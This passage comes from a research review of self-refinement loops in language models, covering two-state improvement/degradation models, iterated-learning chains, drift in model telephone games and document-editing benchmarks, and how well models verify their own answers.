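- If it discards right and wrong drafts equally often, the long-run accuracy is 40%, the same as a single fresh answer.
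- If it discards 50% of wrong drafts and 20% of right ones, then i = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and d = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The long-run accuracy is 62.5%.
- If it discards 20% of wrong drafts and 50% of right ones, the long-run accuracy is 21%.

A weak check moves the limit only slightly. If the model discards 55% of wrong drafts and 45% of right ones, the limit is 45%, however many rounds it runs.

The prompt also affects the limit. When Yang and colleagues used the prompt "Are you sure?", Llama 3 8B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell toward a limit below its starting point. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which introduced the two measures that their theory uses, reports that prompts that make a model better at fixing wrong answers tend to make it worse at keeping right ones. A more forceful prompt can therefore make the loop reach its limit sooner without raising that limit.

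Yang and colleagues write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning loops without outside help, because the limits they measured were not very high. If something outside the model stopped it from ever changing a right answer to a wrong one, d would be zero and the limit would be 100%.

### Eighty rounds on nine hard problems

Liu and colleagues provide the most striking evidence that loops correct errors. They tested DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on the output of a model with about 600 billion, on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for high-school students. On nine of the problems, the model's most common answer across 128 separate attempts was wrong.

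Each round consisted of a critique and a revision, as in Self-Refine, but the model saw only the problem and its latest solution, not the earlier drafts. The loop continued regardless of the critique. For each problem, Liu and colleagues ran 64 separate loops of up to 80 rounds and took the most common answer across the last ten rounds of every loop. That answer was correct on five of the nine problems.

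| Problem | Fresh attempts that were right | Answers right after the loop | Vote right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side length of a hexagon | 18.1% | 80.2% | Yes |
| Circles inside a triangle | 6.3% | 65.3% | Yes |
| Sequence of fractions | 7.5% | 40.2% | Yes |
| Distances in a pentagon | 0.0% | 25.2% | Yes |
| Regions of a divided disk | 7.5% | 20.0% | Yes |
| Function with two equal minima | 3.8% | 6.3% | No |
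| Rectangles in a 12-sided figure | 0.6% | 0.2% | No |
| Sums of three cubes | 0.6% | 0.0% | No |
| Intersections of two graphs | 0.0% | 0.0% | No |

On three of the five solved problems, most answers were wrong. The vote still succeeded because right answers all count toward the same value, while wrong answers can be split among several. On the disk problem, 128 of the 640 answers were right, and no single wrong value among the other 512 got more than 128 votes.

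Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Before the loop, 18.1% of fresh attempts at the hexagon problem were right, a larger share than on the disk problem, but one wrong answer was even more common. If a model strongly tends toward one mistake, a vote across many loops will select that mistake by a wide margin.

The pentagon problem shows how a flawed check can help. It asks for the smallest possible total distance from a point to the five corners. In one round, the model's solution gave a total of about 74.37. To test this, the model tried another point and calculated a total of 70.07. The total there is actually about 71.78, and the true minimum is about 70.91. But the second point still had a smaller total than the model's solution, so the model was right to reject that solution. Its revision then reached the correct final answer, although the reasoning was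 muddled. Finding any point with a smaller total is enough to show that a claimed minimum is too high, and is much easier than finding the true minimum.

The loop also raised the average accuracy of a single run across the full set of problems, from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 examination and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 examination. With voting, the small model outperformed single attempts by the large model that had taught it.

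These gains took a lot of computation. Eighty rounds on one hard problem used about 10 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The 64 loops made roughly 80 times as many calls to the model as the 128 fresh attempts. But more fresh attempts would probably not have matched the loops' results, because a larger vote only makes the answer that was already most common more likely to win.

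The nine problems also suited the method. A model that is right 5% of the time has few right answers to lose, so a loop helps even if a right answer is many times more likely to degrade than a wrong one is to improve. Liu and colleagues say that convergence to a correct solution is guaranteed if improvement is slightly more likely than degradation, but this guarantee requires a vote over many loops. In a single loop, if i is only slightly larger than d, the probability of a correct answer approaches a limit only slightly above 50%.

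They compared their loop with a design by Huang and Yang that relies more on the model's verdicts. That design accepts a solution after five consecutive passes and gives up after ten consecutive failures. With the same small model, it solved only two of the nine problems. It often gave up too early, and on one problem it accepted wrong answers. If a model passes a wrong solution 80% of the time, and its verdicts are independent, the solution has a 33% chance of passing five times in a row. Liu and colleagues analyzed a version without the rule for giving up. They proved that if a wrong solution is at least as likely to pass five times in a row as to be repaired by a revision, a loop that starts wrong will end up right at most half the time. Weak checks are therefore more useful for guiding revisions than for deciding when to stop.

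### When rounds change little on average

A third view is that refinement changes many individual answers but has little effect on overall accuracy. In the two-state model, this happens when long-run accuracy equals starting accuracy. *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the neutral case. A related idea in research on debate between models is the martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

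One reason to expect the neutral case is that a model usually writes its own first draft, so the draft already comes from its default answer distribution. If the loop also converges to that distribution, average accuracy does not change. The pessimistic theory therefore predicts a loss only when the first draft is better than the model's usual answer, perhaps because a person or a stronger model wrote it. Experiments with planted answers, like those of Yang and colleagues, are useful because a loop tested only on the model's own drafts can look stable even though it would make a better draft worse.

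In tests by Wang and colleagues, repeated rethinking barely changed the accuracy of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. It solved 94.2% of a set of competition problems at first, 94.6% after 8 rounds and 93.8% after 64. A weaker 8-billion-parameter model improved from 71.1% to 90.5% on grade-school problems in 8 rounds, and reached 90.8% after 64. Unlike QwQ-32B, which started near its limit, the weaker model had a lot of room to improve.

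Average accuracy can stay flat under revision because repairs and new errors roughly balance, or because few answers change. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports an example of each. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired 27 of its 99 wrong answers to grade-school problems and spoiled 31 of its 1,220 right ones. Those rates imply a limit of 91.5%, close to its starting accuracy of 92.5%. Many of its attempts reached a length limit before it had finished reasoning, so a longer allowance might change the rates. OLMo-3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, had 533 right answers both before and after revision because the procedure kept almost every original answer. If i and d were both zero, a planted answer would stay in place however many times the loop ran, whereas at Phi-4's rates its effect would gradually disappear.

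### How far the assumptions hold

The formulas assume that i and d stay the same in every round. Yang and colleagues found that they were nearly constant for Llama 3 8B. But *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model corrected 20% of its errors in the first round and then stalled. With a constant 20% chance of repair and no losses, it would have corrected 36% after two rounds and 49% after three. GPT-3.5 and Claude continued to improve through the third round, reaching 68% and 61%. The paper suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, and a slip is easier to fix than a misunderstanding of the problem.

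Progress can stall when some errors are easier to repair than others, even if the chance of repairing each one never changes. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers. Half have a 40% chance of being repaired in each round, the other half can't be repaired, and right answers stay right. The first round repairs 20 of the 100 wrong answers, or 20%. The second repairs 12 of the remaining 80, or 15%, and the third repairs about 7 of the remaining 68, or 11%. The average chance of repair falls because the easy errors disappear first, so a forecast based on the first round would be too optimistic.

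The same effect complicates evidence that models get worse at checking their answers over time. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that self-verification deteriorates over successive rounds, and that loops guided by it break more answers than they fix. But the paper groups problems by the round in which the model accepted its answer. Problems that reach later rounds are probably harder, so their difficulty, rather than repetition, may explain part of the decline.

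The two-state model also assumes that a draft's history does not matter once we know whether the draft is right. Yang and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the language model receives only the latest answer. That makes the sequence of answers a Markov chain, but not the sequence of "right" and "wrong" labels. A wrong solution with one arithmetic slip is easier to repair than one that misreads the question, and a solution that has stayed wrong for ten rounds is more likely to be hard to repair, so its history helps predict whether it will be corrected.

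Reitich tested this assumption in a sequence of three models. Mistral solved a problem, then solved it again after seeing a solution by Llama 3.2, and Qwen 2.5 checked the result and replaced it if it found a fault. If only the current status mattered, multiplying the chances for the two later stages would give the chances for the whole sequence. The two calculations agreed closely on average, but they differed by 13 percentage points for one group of problems. The assumption seems to be a reasonable approximation over two stages, but this test provides little evidence that it would hold over eighty.

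A more serious problem is that averages over questions can mislead when the questions change. Wang and colleagues used averages for each dataset because their estimates of i and d for individual questions were too unstable. In another experiment, Reitich had one model solve arithmetic problems after seeing another model's solution. Average rates predicted the final accuracy to within about 0.8 percentage points when the mix of problems stayed the same. When the test contained only problems of one level of complexity, the typical error rose to 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8.

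Very different loops can also have the same average accuracy. A long-run accuracy of 67% might mean that each question comes out right in two-thirds of runs, or that two-thirds of questions always come out right and the rest never do. A vote across 64 independent runs would bring accuracy close to 100% in the first case but leave it at 67% in the second. The results of Liu and colleagues fall between these extremes. After the loop, 80% of answers were right on the hexagon problem, but none were right on two others, where voting could not have helped.

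## Whether each round still sees the source

In Griffiths and Kalish's theorem, each learner sees only the previous learner's output. Many refinement loops also give the model the source. Self-Refine repeats the original question in every round, and a loop that refines a summary can include the document each time. Including the source changes the loop's final output, but it helps much less than new evidence would.

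### When the question stays in view

The proof of the theorem needs only a small change. Here q is the question, h is the answer the model currently favors, y is the draft, and P(h|q) is the default answer distribution. In each round, the model reads q and y, adopts an answer with probability P(h|y,q), and writes a new draft with probability P(y|h,q). The proof starts by supposing that the current answer follows the default distribution.

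1. The chance that the model writes draft y is the sum of P(y|h,q) × P(h|q) over all answers, which is P(y|q).
2. In the next round, the model reads y and adopts answer h with probability P(y|h,q) × P(h|q) ÷ P(y|q), by Bayes' rule.
3. Multiplying the two cancels P(y|q) and leaves P(y|h,q) × P(h|q).
4. Summing over all drafts leaves P(h|q).

The next answer therefore also follows the default distribution, as does every later one. As in the original theorem, the first draft's influence fades over a long loop, but the question still affects every answer because every probability in the proof depends on q.

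In the museum example, people start with a 20% probability that the museum closes on Tuesdays, and a long chain ends at Tuesday 20% of the time. Now suppose everyone in the chain also reads the same leaflet, listing Tuesday as the closing day. Such leaflets are right 90% of the time. The weight for Tuesday is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the weight for Monday is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so someone who has read only the leaflet gives Tuesday a probability of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. A long chain of readers also ends at Tuesday about 69% of the time, which is much better than 20% but no better than asking one person who has read only the leaflet.

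Rereading the source protects more when the source determines more of the output. If leaflets were right 99.9% of the time, the chain would end at Tuesday 99.6% of the time. Likewise, when a contract states a delivery date, a model's own expectations about delivery dates have little influence. A request for a moving story about a lighthouse specifies almost nothing, so the model has to draw most of the story from its expectations, however often it rereads the request.

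### Rereading is not new evidence

If the leaflet has a misprint, every reader sees it, but separate sources can correct each other. Each independent report of "Tuesday" that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of Tuesday by nine. The odds start at 1 to 4, so one report raises the probability of Tuesday to 69%, two raise it to 95%, and three to 99.5%. Reading one leaflet three times should leave the probability at 69%. A model that counted each rereading as further support would make the same mistake as the jurors who counted one trial twice.

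This assumes that a reader takes in everything on the first pass. Someone who skims a long contract may miss a clause and notice it on the second reading, and a model may do the same. Rereading can then recover information, but never more than the document contains.

An experiment with human chains gives some support for this exception. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013), in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*, returned to the task of matching one bar's height to another's width, and started every chain with a falling line. There were five chains in each of three conditions:

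| What each person trained on | Chains that switched to a rising line | Chains that still held the falling line after 11 people |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pairs of bars, once each | 5 | 0 |
| 4 pairs of bars, ten times each | 2 | 3 |
| 40 different pairs, once each | 2 | 3 |

The falling line was preserved as well when people saw four pairs ten times each as when they saw forty different pairs. Griffiths and colleagues suspect that people perceive or remember the bars imprecisely. If so, seeing a pair again can still help. Five chains per condition are too few to rule out a moderate difference between repeated and new pairs.

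The experiment also shows that chains drift more slowly when each person passes on more. In the simplest version of their mathematical model, learners estimate an average from m observations, and each generation keeps this share of the remaining distance from the prior:

c = m ÷ (m + r)

Here r is the variance of a single observation divided by the variance of the prior. If r is 1, learners who see four observations keep 80% of the distance from the prior mean in each generation, so 9% of it remains after 11 generations. With forty observations, 76% remains.

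### New evidence in every round

Beppu and Griffiths (2009), in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, studied chains in which each learner also receives new data from the world. They found that the result depends on what learners pass on.

In one version, learners pass on examples that their successors can't tell from data about the world. Suppose the museum closes on Tuesdays, and each person in the chain asks a different guard, who names the right day 90% of the time, and also hears one remark from the previous person. A person who heard only a guard would adopt Tuesday 63% of the time. In the chain, the share falls to 60% for the second person and 58% for the third, and approaches 57%. The remarks lower accuracy because listeners trust them as much as the guards' reports. In the long run, remarks are right only about 55% of the time, compared with 90% for guards, because the people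 making them often believe the wrong day.

Similarly, in the general analysis, learners far down such a chain do no better than a single learner who has only the data from the world. Each round brings in fresh evidence, but the evidence doesn't build up because each learner reduces everything they know to a few examples.

In the other version, learners pass on the probability they give to every hypothesis. The next learner uses these probabilities as a prior and updates them with new data, which is equivalent to one person collecting all the observations. If nine of the first ten guards say "Tuesday" and one says "Monday", the odds of Tuesday rise from 1:4 to about 10,000,000:1. With enough data, the chain reaches the truth, no matter how little each learner adds.

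Beppu and Griffiths found the same contrast in people learning how one quantity depends on another. Whalen, Maurits and colleagues (2014) report in *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* that groups who passed on examples did no better than individuals with data from the world, while groups who passed on their theories eventually learned the correct relationship.

Bryson, in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, disputes the negative result. Bryson suspects that the experiment was too short and too small to detect slow progress, and points to simulated languages that become more regular over generations even though learners only observe one another. The first objection is fair, since a failure to find improvement is weak evidence that none exists. The second has less bearing on refinement loops, because a language improves when it becomes easier to pass on,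 whereas an answer that does so may still be false.

A refinement loop usually passes on something in between, a single answer identified as someone's answer. Whalen and colleagues tested this case with 927 people in 45 chains. Each person had to work out which of eight blocks were "blickets". They saw a machine test two, four or six of the blocks, with a light that was right 90% of the time, and they saw how the previous person had sorted all eight. Mistakes generally became less common over the first few generations and then leveled off, as the study's model had predicted. Improvement depended on the difficulty of the category and on how many blocks each person saw tested. A single answer carries enough information for some progress, but it leaves out how sure the previous person was and why.

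For a loop that receives new evidence, such as program test results, this is a reason to pass on the results along with the latest draft. If each round receives only the revised program, the loop can fix a fault and later reintroduce it, because the input includes no record of the test that exposed it.

### Chains that drift in a common direction

Output-only loops have neither protection. The broadest test of such loops is the telephone game by Perez and colleagues. They ran five 50-generation chains from each of 20 human-written texts, using six models and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. Software scored every text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

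The line they fitted for each property has this form:

final value = I + s × initial value

They treated all 50 generations as one step and located the attractor at the value that step would leave unchanged. Setting the final value equal to the initial value gives a position of I ÷ (1 − s), and the attractor's strength is 1 − s. If I is 0.3 and s is 0.25, the attractor lies at 0.4 and has a strength of 0.75. A text that starts at −0.8 would then reach 0.1 after 50 generations and about 0.33 after 100.

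All 72 combinations of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition, but the definition is loose because any slope between −1 and 1 counts. The toxicity and positivity scores are also bounded, so even random changes would tend to move the most extreme texts inward and reduce the slope. An attractor strength of 0.1 is therefore weak evidence of a pull, while a strength of 0.9 is hard to explain by chance.

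The pull was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. A follow-up experiment varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed, and confirmed that looser instructions produce stronger attractors. This fits the Bayesian account, in which prior expectations determine whatever the evidence doesn't. The strongest effects therefore come from the tasks least like refinement, since continuing a story doesn't require preserving it.

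The direction of the changes is better evidence of a pull than the slopes alone. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. Random copying errors would not give each model its own direction. Training models to follow instructions also made the texts they settled on shorter and harder.

The telephone game therefore shows two of the three signs of a pull, a consistent direction and convergence from different starting points. Testing for the third, a match with a separately measured prior, would require asking each model for fresh texts and checking whether their length and tone matched the attractors. A single fitted line can also miss clusters in the scores. The two Llama models' positivity scores gathered around two values, so an attractor calculated from the average could lie where few texts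 ended up.

Perez and colleagues also cite an earlier study, *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023). The models in it favored much the same content as people do, including gender stereotypes, threats, social information, and negative over positive news. This consistent bias suggests that the models learned human preferences from human writing. But a bias in what survives does not show that chains with different starting points end up alike.

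Small changes to an instruction can alter how a chain behaves. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) describes a rerun of another telephone game, in which 15 agents passed on a message "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the meaning decayed faster. The decay was not statistically distinguishable from that in chains told to be as inaccurate as possible, but with p = 0.079 the two may well differ. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, found that repeated paraphrasing settled into a stable region of meaning, whereas repeated negation by the same model did not. An attractor therefore depends on the instruction as well as the model, so it is risky to call it the model's prior.

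### Chains that settle near their starting point

A tightly worded instruction can stop a loop before it drifts far. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise 50 conference abstracts for ten rounds. They counted an abstract as settled once two revisions in a row each changed less than 2% of the text and altered its length by less than 3%. Abstracts settled after an average of 1.4 rounds with randomness at its minimum and 2.4 rounds at the default setting. At the default setting, the size of the edits fell by about 60% per round toward a floor of 0.7%.

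The prompt encouraged this result with instructions to keep sentences that were already optimal and to avoid needless synonyms. Nearly all of the source remained available mainly because the model copied most of the abstract each time.

Two results hint that revision moves text toward a particular style. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which rated the meaning as intact, raised its average score for conciseness from 3.9 to 5.0 out of 5. The first revision also changed 7.6% of the text in abstracts from 2020, compared with 5.9% in those from 2025. Perhaps the recent abstracts changed less because their authors already write more like language models, often with help from them. But there were only 15 abstracts from 2020, and scientific writing may have changed for other reasons. Stronger evidence would require revision chains that start from different drafts of the same abstract.

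Geng and colleagues found a similar dependence on the starting text over 50 rounds of rephrasing single sentences. When the model always chose the most probable next word, most chains soon began to repeat themselves, whereas random sampling kept producing new versions. Longer starting sentences generally led to more distinct versions. The correlation was as high as 0.64 for GPT-4o-mini on book summaries, but near zero or slightly negative in some other tests. Alternating between two prompts also produced more variety but didn't eliminate repeats.

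Unlike the chains in the theorem, these seem to have many small attractors, each close to the text that leads to it. Fifty rounds may be too few for sampled chains to move from one attractor to another, but most practical loops stop much sooner.

### Chains that lose the original content

Errors can build up more in translation. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. In the original story of one chain through Thai, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from the vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined instead, and the fine was in dollars. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after hitting a rock, and there had been an explosion.

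To measure such changes, Mohamed and colleagues split each translated text into claims and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them against the original. This catches invented and altered facts, but a text that leaves facts out can still score well. On news articles, Llama 3.1 8B lost accuracy more than four times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. They suggest this is because the models' training data contained less Thai.

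They also mixed models within a chain by choosing one at random for each translation. A mixture of Llama and Mistral did slightly worse than either model alone when translating through French. Through Thai, it did better than Mistral but worse than Llama, so the stronger model seems to have prevented only some of the damage.

Three setups used more complicated chains that passed each document through several languages. Only 5% to 8% of the claims were still supported after ten rounds, and all three setups reached 4% after 100. These matching scores show that little of the original remained, but they don't show that the outputs converged, since two texts can both score 4% and have nothing in common.

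The effect of temperature suggests that much of this loss was accumulated error. At a temperature near zero, Llama's accuracy when translating through French dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. At a temperature of 1, it kept falling. If the most probable translations led step by step to a text far from the original, lowering the temperature should not have stopped the drift so soon. A weaker pull toward the model's priors remains possible, because random changes can also move a chain away from a text it would otherwise keep reproducing and on toward another. The accuracy scores can't distinguish such a pull from accumulated error, since they measure only distance from the original.

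*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a larger study, found the same kind of loss in ordinary office work. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, from accounts to sheet music. Each task pairs an edit with a second one that should reverse it. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then, in a new session, merge the files back in date order. After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, a program compares the result with the original.

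The model sees the current document, the instruction and some unrelated files, but never the original. Scores are out of 100:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

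The three best models lost an average of 25 points. Laban and colleagues describe this as corrupting 25% of the content, but the score weights some parts of a document more heavily than others, so a 25-point loss does not mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. Short tests did not reliably predict the results of long ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two edits but were nearly 16 points apart after twenty.

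The damage also depended on the material. Seventeen of the 19 models scored at least 98 on Python programs after 20 edits, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Removing the unrelated files raised its overall score from 71.5 to 77.8.

GPT-5.4's score fell more slowly after the first two edits. At the initial rate, it would have been about 56 after twenty edits. The slowdown may not mean that documents were approaching a stable form, because the average also falls more slowly once the most fragile documents have broken. After 100 edits, the score was below 60 and still falling.

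About 80% of the loss came from round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points, and 55% of GPT-5.4's runs had at least one such drop within 20 edits. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly kept it but got it wrong. Occasional large drops look more like accidents than a steady pull, although a model could also replace an unusual detail with a familiar one in a single step. To tell which happened, researchers would have to examine the replacements, because a similarity score shows only that something changed. If the amounts of butter in damaged recipes moved toward those in typical recipes, that would be evidence of a prior.

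DELEGATE-52 therefore provides strong evidence of accumulated error but so far none of convergence. Its scores are also likely to date quickly, since newer models may lose much less. The score rose from 14.7 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026.

Giving models tools to read and write files and run code did not help. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3 with tools, three points lower than without them. Tools could let a model change one line and leave the rest untouched, but GPT-5.4 still wrote files out by hand in about half of its edits, and it risked introducing an error in every passage it rewrote.

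Showing the model the original document in every round would make these tasks easy, because the original is the right answer. In ordinary work, edits are supposed to change the document, so the original soon goes out of date. A more useful source is the version from just before each edit, together with the instruction. Comparing that version with the edited one can expose an unrequested change while the correct text is still available. If nobody catches the error then, the model in an output-only loop will treat it as part of the document from the next round on.

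## Whether a model can judge its own answers

A loop that keeps the question in context but receives no new evidence can still improve an answer if the model revises wrong drafts differently from right ones. If it revises both in the same way, the loop drifts to the model's default answers. Much therefore depends on how well the model can tell good drafts from bad ones, which varies greatly by task.

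### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this ability by having a model filter its own answers. The model answers each question many times and then scores every answer. The researchers keep the answers with high scores and calculate how much more accurate these are than the full set. With f for the model that writes the answers and g for the model that scores them:

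gap(f, g) = J(f, keeping only the answers that g scores highly) − J(f)

J is the average quality of the answers, such as the share that are right. In self-refinement, f and g are the same model.

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and its check accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right ones and 30 wrong ones, so 52% of the kept answers are right, a gap of 12 points over the original 40%. If the check accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, however strict the check was.

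A model that is already right 99% of the time can't have a gap above one point, so Song and colleagues also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. In the example, if the same rates hold for every question, the relative gap is 12 ÷ 60, or about 20%.

A loop can raise accuracy more than a single filter using the same check, because it checks the surviving draft again in every round. At these rates, a loop that replaces each rejected draft with a fresh answer approaches the 62.5% calculated earlier, because right drafts last five rounds on average and wrong ones last two.

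Real revisions usually build on the draft, so a model can sometimes repair an error it doesn't recognize. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Claude 3 Haiku identified only 10% of its wrong solutions to grade-school problems as wrong, yet it repaired 29% of them when told to check and correct its work. GPT-3.5 identified 82% and repaired 27%. Haiku probably just solved the problems again. These tests used only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored perfectly on detection, and the tests couldn't show how often a model changes a right answer to a wrong one.

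When the same experiment gave the models their own guesses about where the error was, the repair rate fell to 15% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for Haiku. According to the paper's summary, these hints hurt all three models, but in its figures DeepSeek repaired 8 of 30 errors with hints and 5 of 30 without them.

### How the gap varies with size and task

Song and colleagues tested open models with up to 72 billion parameters, drawing 128 answers to each question and measuring how much accuracy improved when each model filtered its answers using its own verdicts. On mathematics problems, filtering gave the smallest models no improvement or lowered their accuracy under nearly every way of asking for a verdict, even though they got some answers right. For some ways of asking, such as having the model reason and then give a score from 1 to 10, the improvement relative to the room for improvement grew steadily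 with training compute.

Some models also checked the answers of others. The gap grew when the checker was stronger and shrank when the writer was stronger, because better writers make subtler mistakes. Both effects apply when a model checks itself, so a more capable model does not necessarily gain more from reviewing its work.

A model can fail to check its answers even when the task is easy to check in principle, as with Sudoku. A finished grid is valid if no number repeats in a row, column or box. On 4-by-4 puzzles, Qwen-2 72B was right 8.8% of the time, and filtering raised this by 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter version was right 2.1% of the time and gained nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training data included examples of people checking mathematics but few of anyone checking a Sudoku.

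They also report that the gap falls almost to zero within two or three rounds. However, each round retrained the model on the answers it had accepted, whereas a refinement loop leaves the model unchanged. The retraining made single answers more accurate but reduced the share of questions on which at least one of many attempts was right. The models may have been rejecting right answers that they rarely produced. A refinement loop could lose such answers too, but this experiment did not test one.

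### Checking facts

A model that doesn't know the capital of Nigeria can't work it out by reasoning, and checking a proposed capital seems to require the same knowledge as naming it. Song and colleagues found almost no gain from having models filter their own answers to 3,610 trivia questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly, and filtering changed that by less than one point.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a larger difference between recognizing facts and recalling them. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could supply it. Further training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition.

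GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern with real facts. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right 50% of the time. When the researchers proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. If it judged its own drafts equally well, discarding the ones it rejected would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%.

GPT-5.4 would probably not judge its own drafts that well. Davidson and colleagues made up the false scores themselves, but a refinement loop has to catch false scores that were plausible enough for the model to have written. The trivia test did use the models' own answers, which may be one reason the gap there was so small. Those models were also older and much weaker than GPT-5.4. Davidson and colleagues did not test self-improvement methods, so we don't know how much of the gap a loop could use.

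Models also have trouble judging answers when facts change. When the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version, models learned to give the new answer but often still confirmed the old one. Such a model might answer "Abuja" when asked for Nigeria's capital but still accept a draft that said "Lagos". More reasoning did not fix this in current models, and it made the GPT-5.4 models more willing to accept both true and false statements.

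### Early results that depended on the answer key

Later work questioned the first reports of successful self-correction. According to Stav and colleagues, Huang, Chen and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks without outside feedback. Some of the earlier gains had depended on using the correct answers, for example to stop the loop once the model got a question right. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues also attributed inflated results to impractical setups and unfair comparisons.

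Stopping revision once an answer is right can raise accuracy a lot, because it reduces the degradation probability to zero. On the multiple-choice reasoning questions described earlier, revision left Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy almost unchanged at about 35%. With an answer key used to keep its right answers, the same revisions would have raised its accuracy to 47.75%. Under this rule, even blind guessing looks like self-correction. Someone who guesses among four options, and guesses again only when wrong, is right 25% of the time after one guess, 44% after two and 58% after three.

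### Tasks where revision works

Stav and colleagues ran newer models without an answer key and found that the benefit of revision depends on the task. The clearest gains came on satisfiability problems, which ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Finding the values can be hard, but a model can check them by substituting them into the formula one clause at a time. Revision eliminated an average of 66% of the errors across the five models.

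The next table converts their counts into improvement and degradation probabilities for two of the models. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of expert-level questions.

| Task | DeepSeek V3.1: wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Claude Haiku 4.5: wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 68% | 0.5% | 74% | 0% |
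| BBEH, open-ended | 22% | 7% | 14% | 24% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 11% | 8% | 20% | 38% |
| HLE, multiple choice | 17% | 63% | 12% | 77% |

On satisfiability problems, both models corrected most of their wrong answers and changed almost none of their correct answers to wrong ones. Extra thinking time alone is unlikely to produce that pattern, so the models were probably checking their answers. If DeepSeek's rates had held in later rounds, its accuracy would have approached 99%.

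The similar-looking accuracy gains on HLE have a different explanation. DeepSeek's accuracy rose significantly, from 13.5% to 20.0%, even though it changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones, because it had so few right answers to begin with. It corrected wrong answers about as often as guessing among six options would. If both rates stayed constant, its accuracy would settle near 22%, so further rounds would add little.

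Within BBEH, revision helped more on tasks that two other language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated as easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65) or as requiring more reasoning (0.54). Film recommendations, which they rated low on both, showed little gain or a loss. The raters may share the tested models' blind spots, but their ratings fit the theory.

Stronger models gained less, partly because they had fewer errors to correct. Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved from 80.9% to 82.3% on the open-ended BBEH tasks and from 97% to 100% on satisfiability. Stav and colleagues compared each revision with the first answer but not with new attempts at the same question, so some of the smaller gains may come from extra computation rather than self-correction.

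The most impressive success is in mathematical proofs. Huang and Yang's verify-and-refine procedure, described earlier, accepts a solution only after it passes five consecutive checks. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and nobody told the model which proofs were right. The task suits this kind of loop because a reader can check a proof step by step without knowing how to find it.

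A mediocre check can become a strict one if a proof must pass it several times. Suppose a model accepts 90% of correct proofs and 30% of wrong ones. If its verdicts are independent, it accepts a correct proof five times in a row 59% of the time, and a wrong one only 0.24% of the time. A correct proof is three times as likely as a wrong one to pass once, but 243 times as likely to pass all five times. The advantage shrinks if the model makes the same mistake each time it reads the proof.

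Asking a model to judge answers in different ways can make the verdicts more independent. Song and colleagues had Qwen-2 1.5B judge mathematics answers by two methods. Choosing between "correct" and "incorrect" gave a gap of 5.3 points, and giving a score with written reasons gave a gap of 2.8. Keeping only the answers that passed both gave a gap of 7.7.

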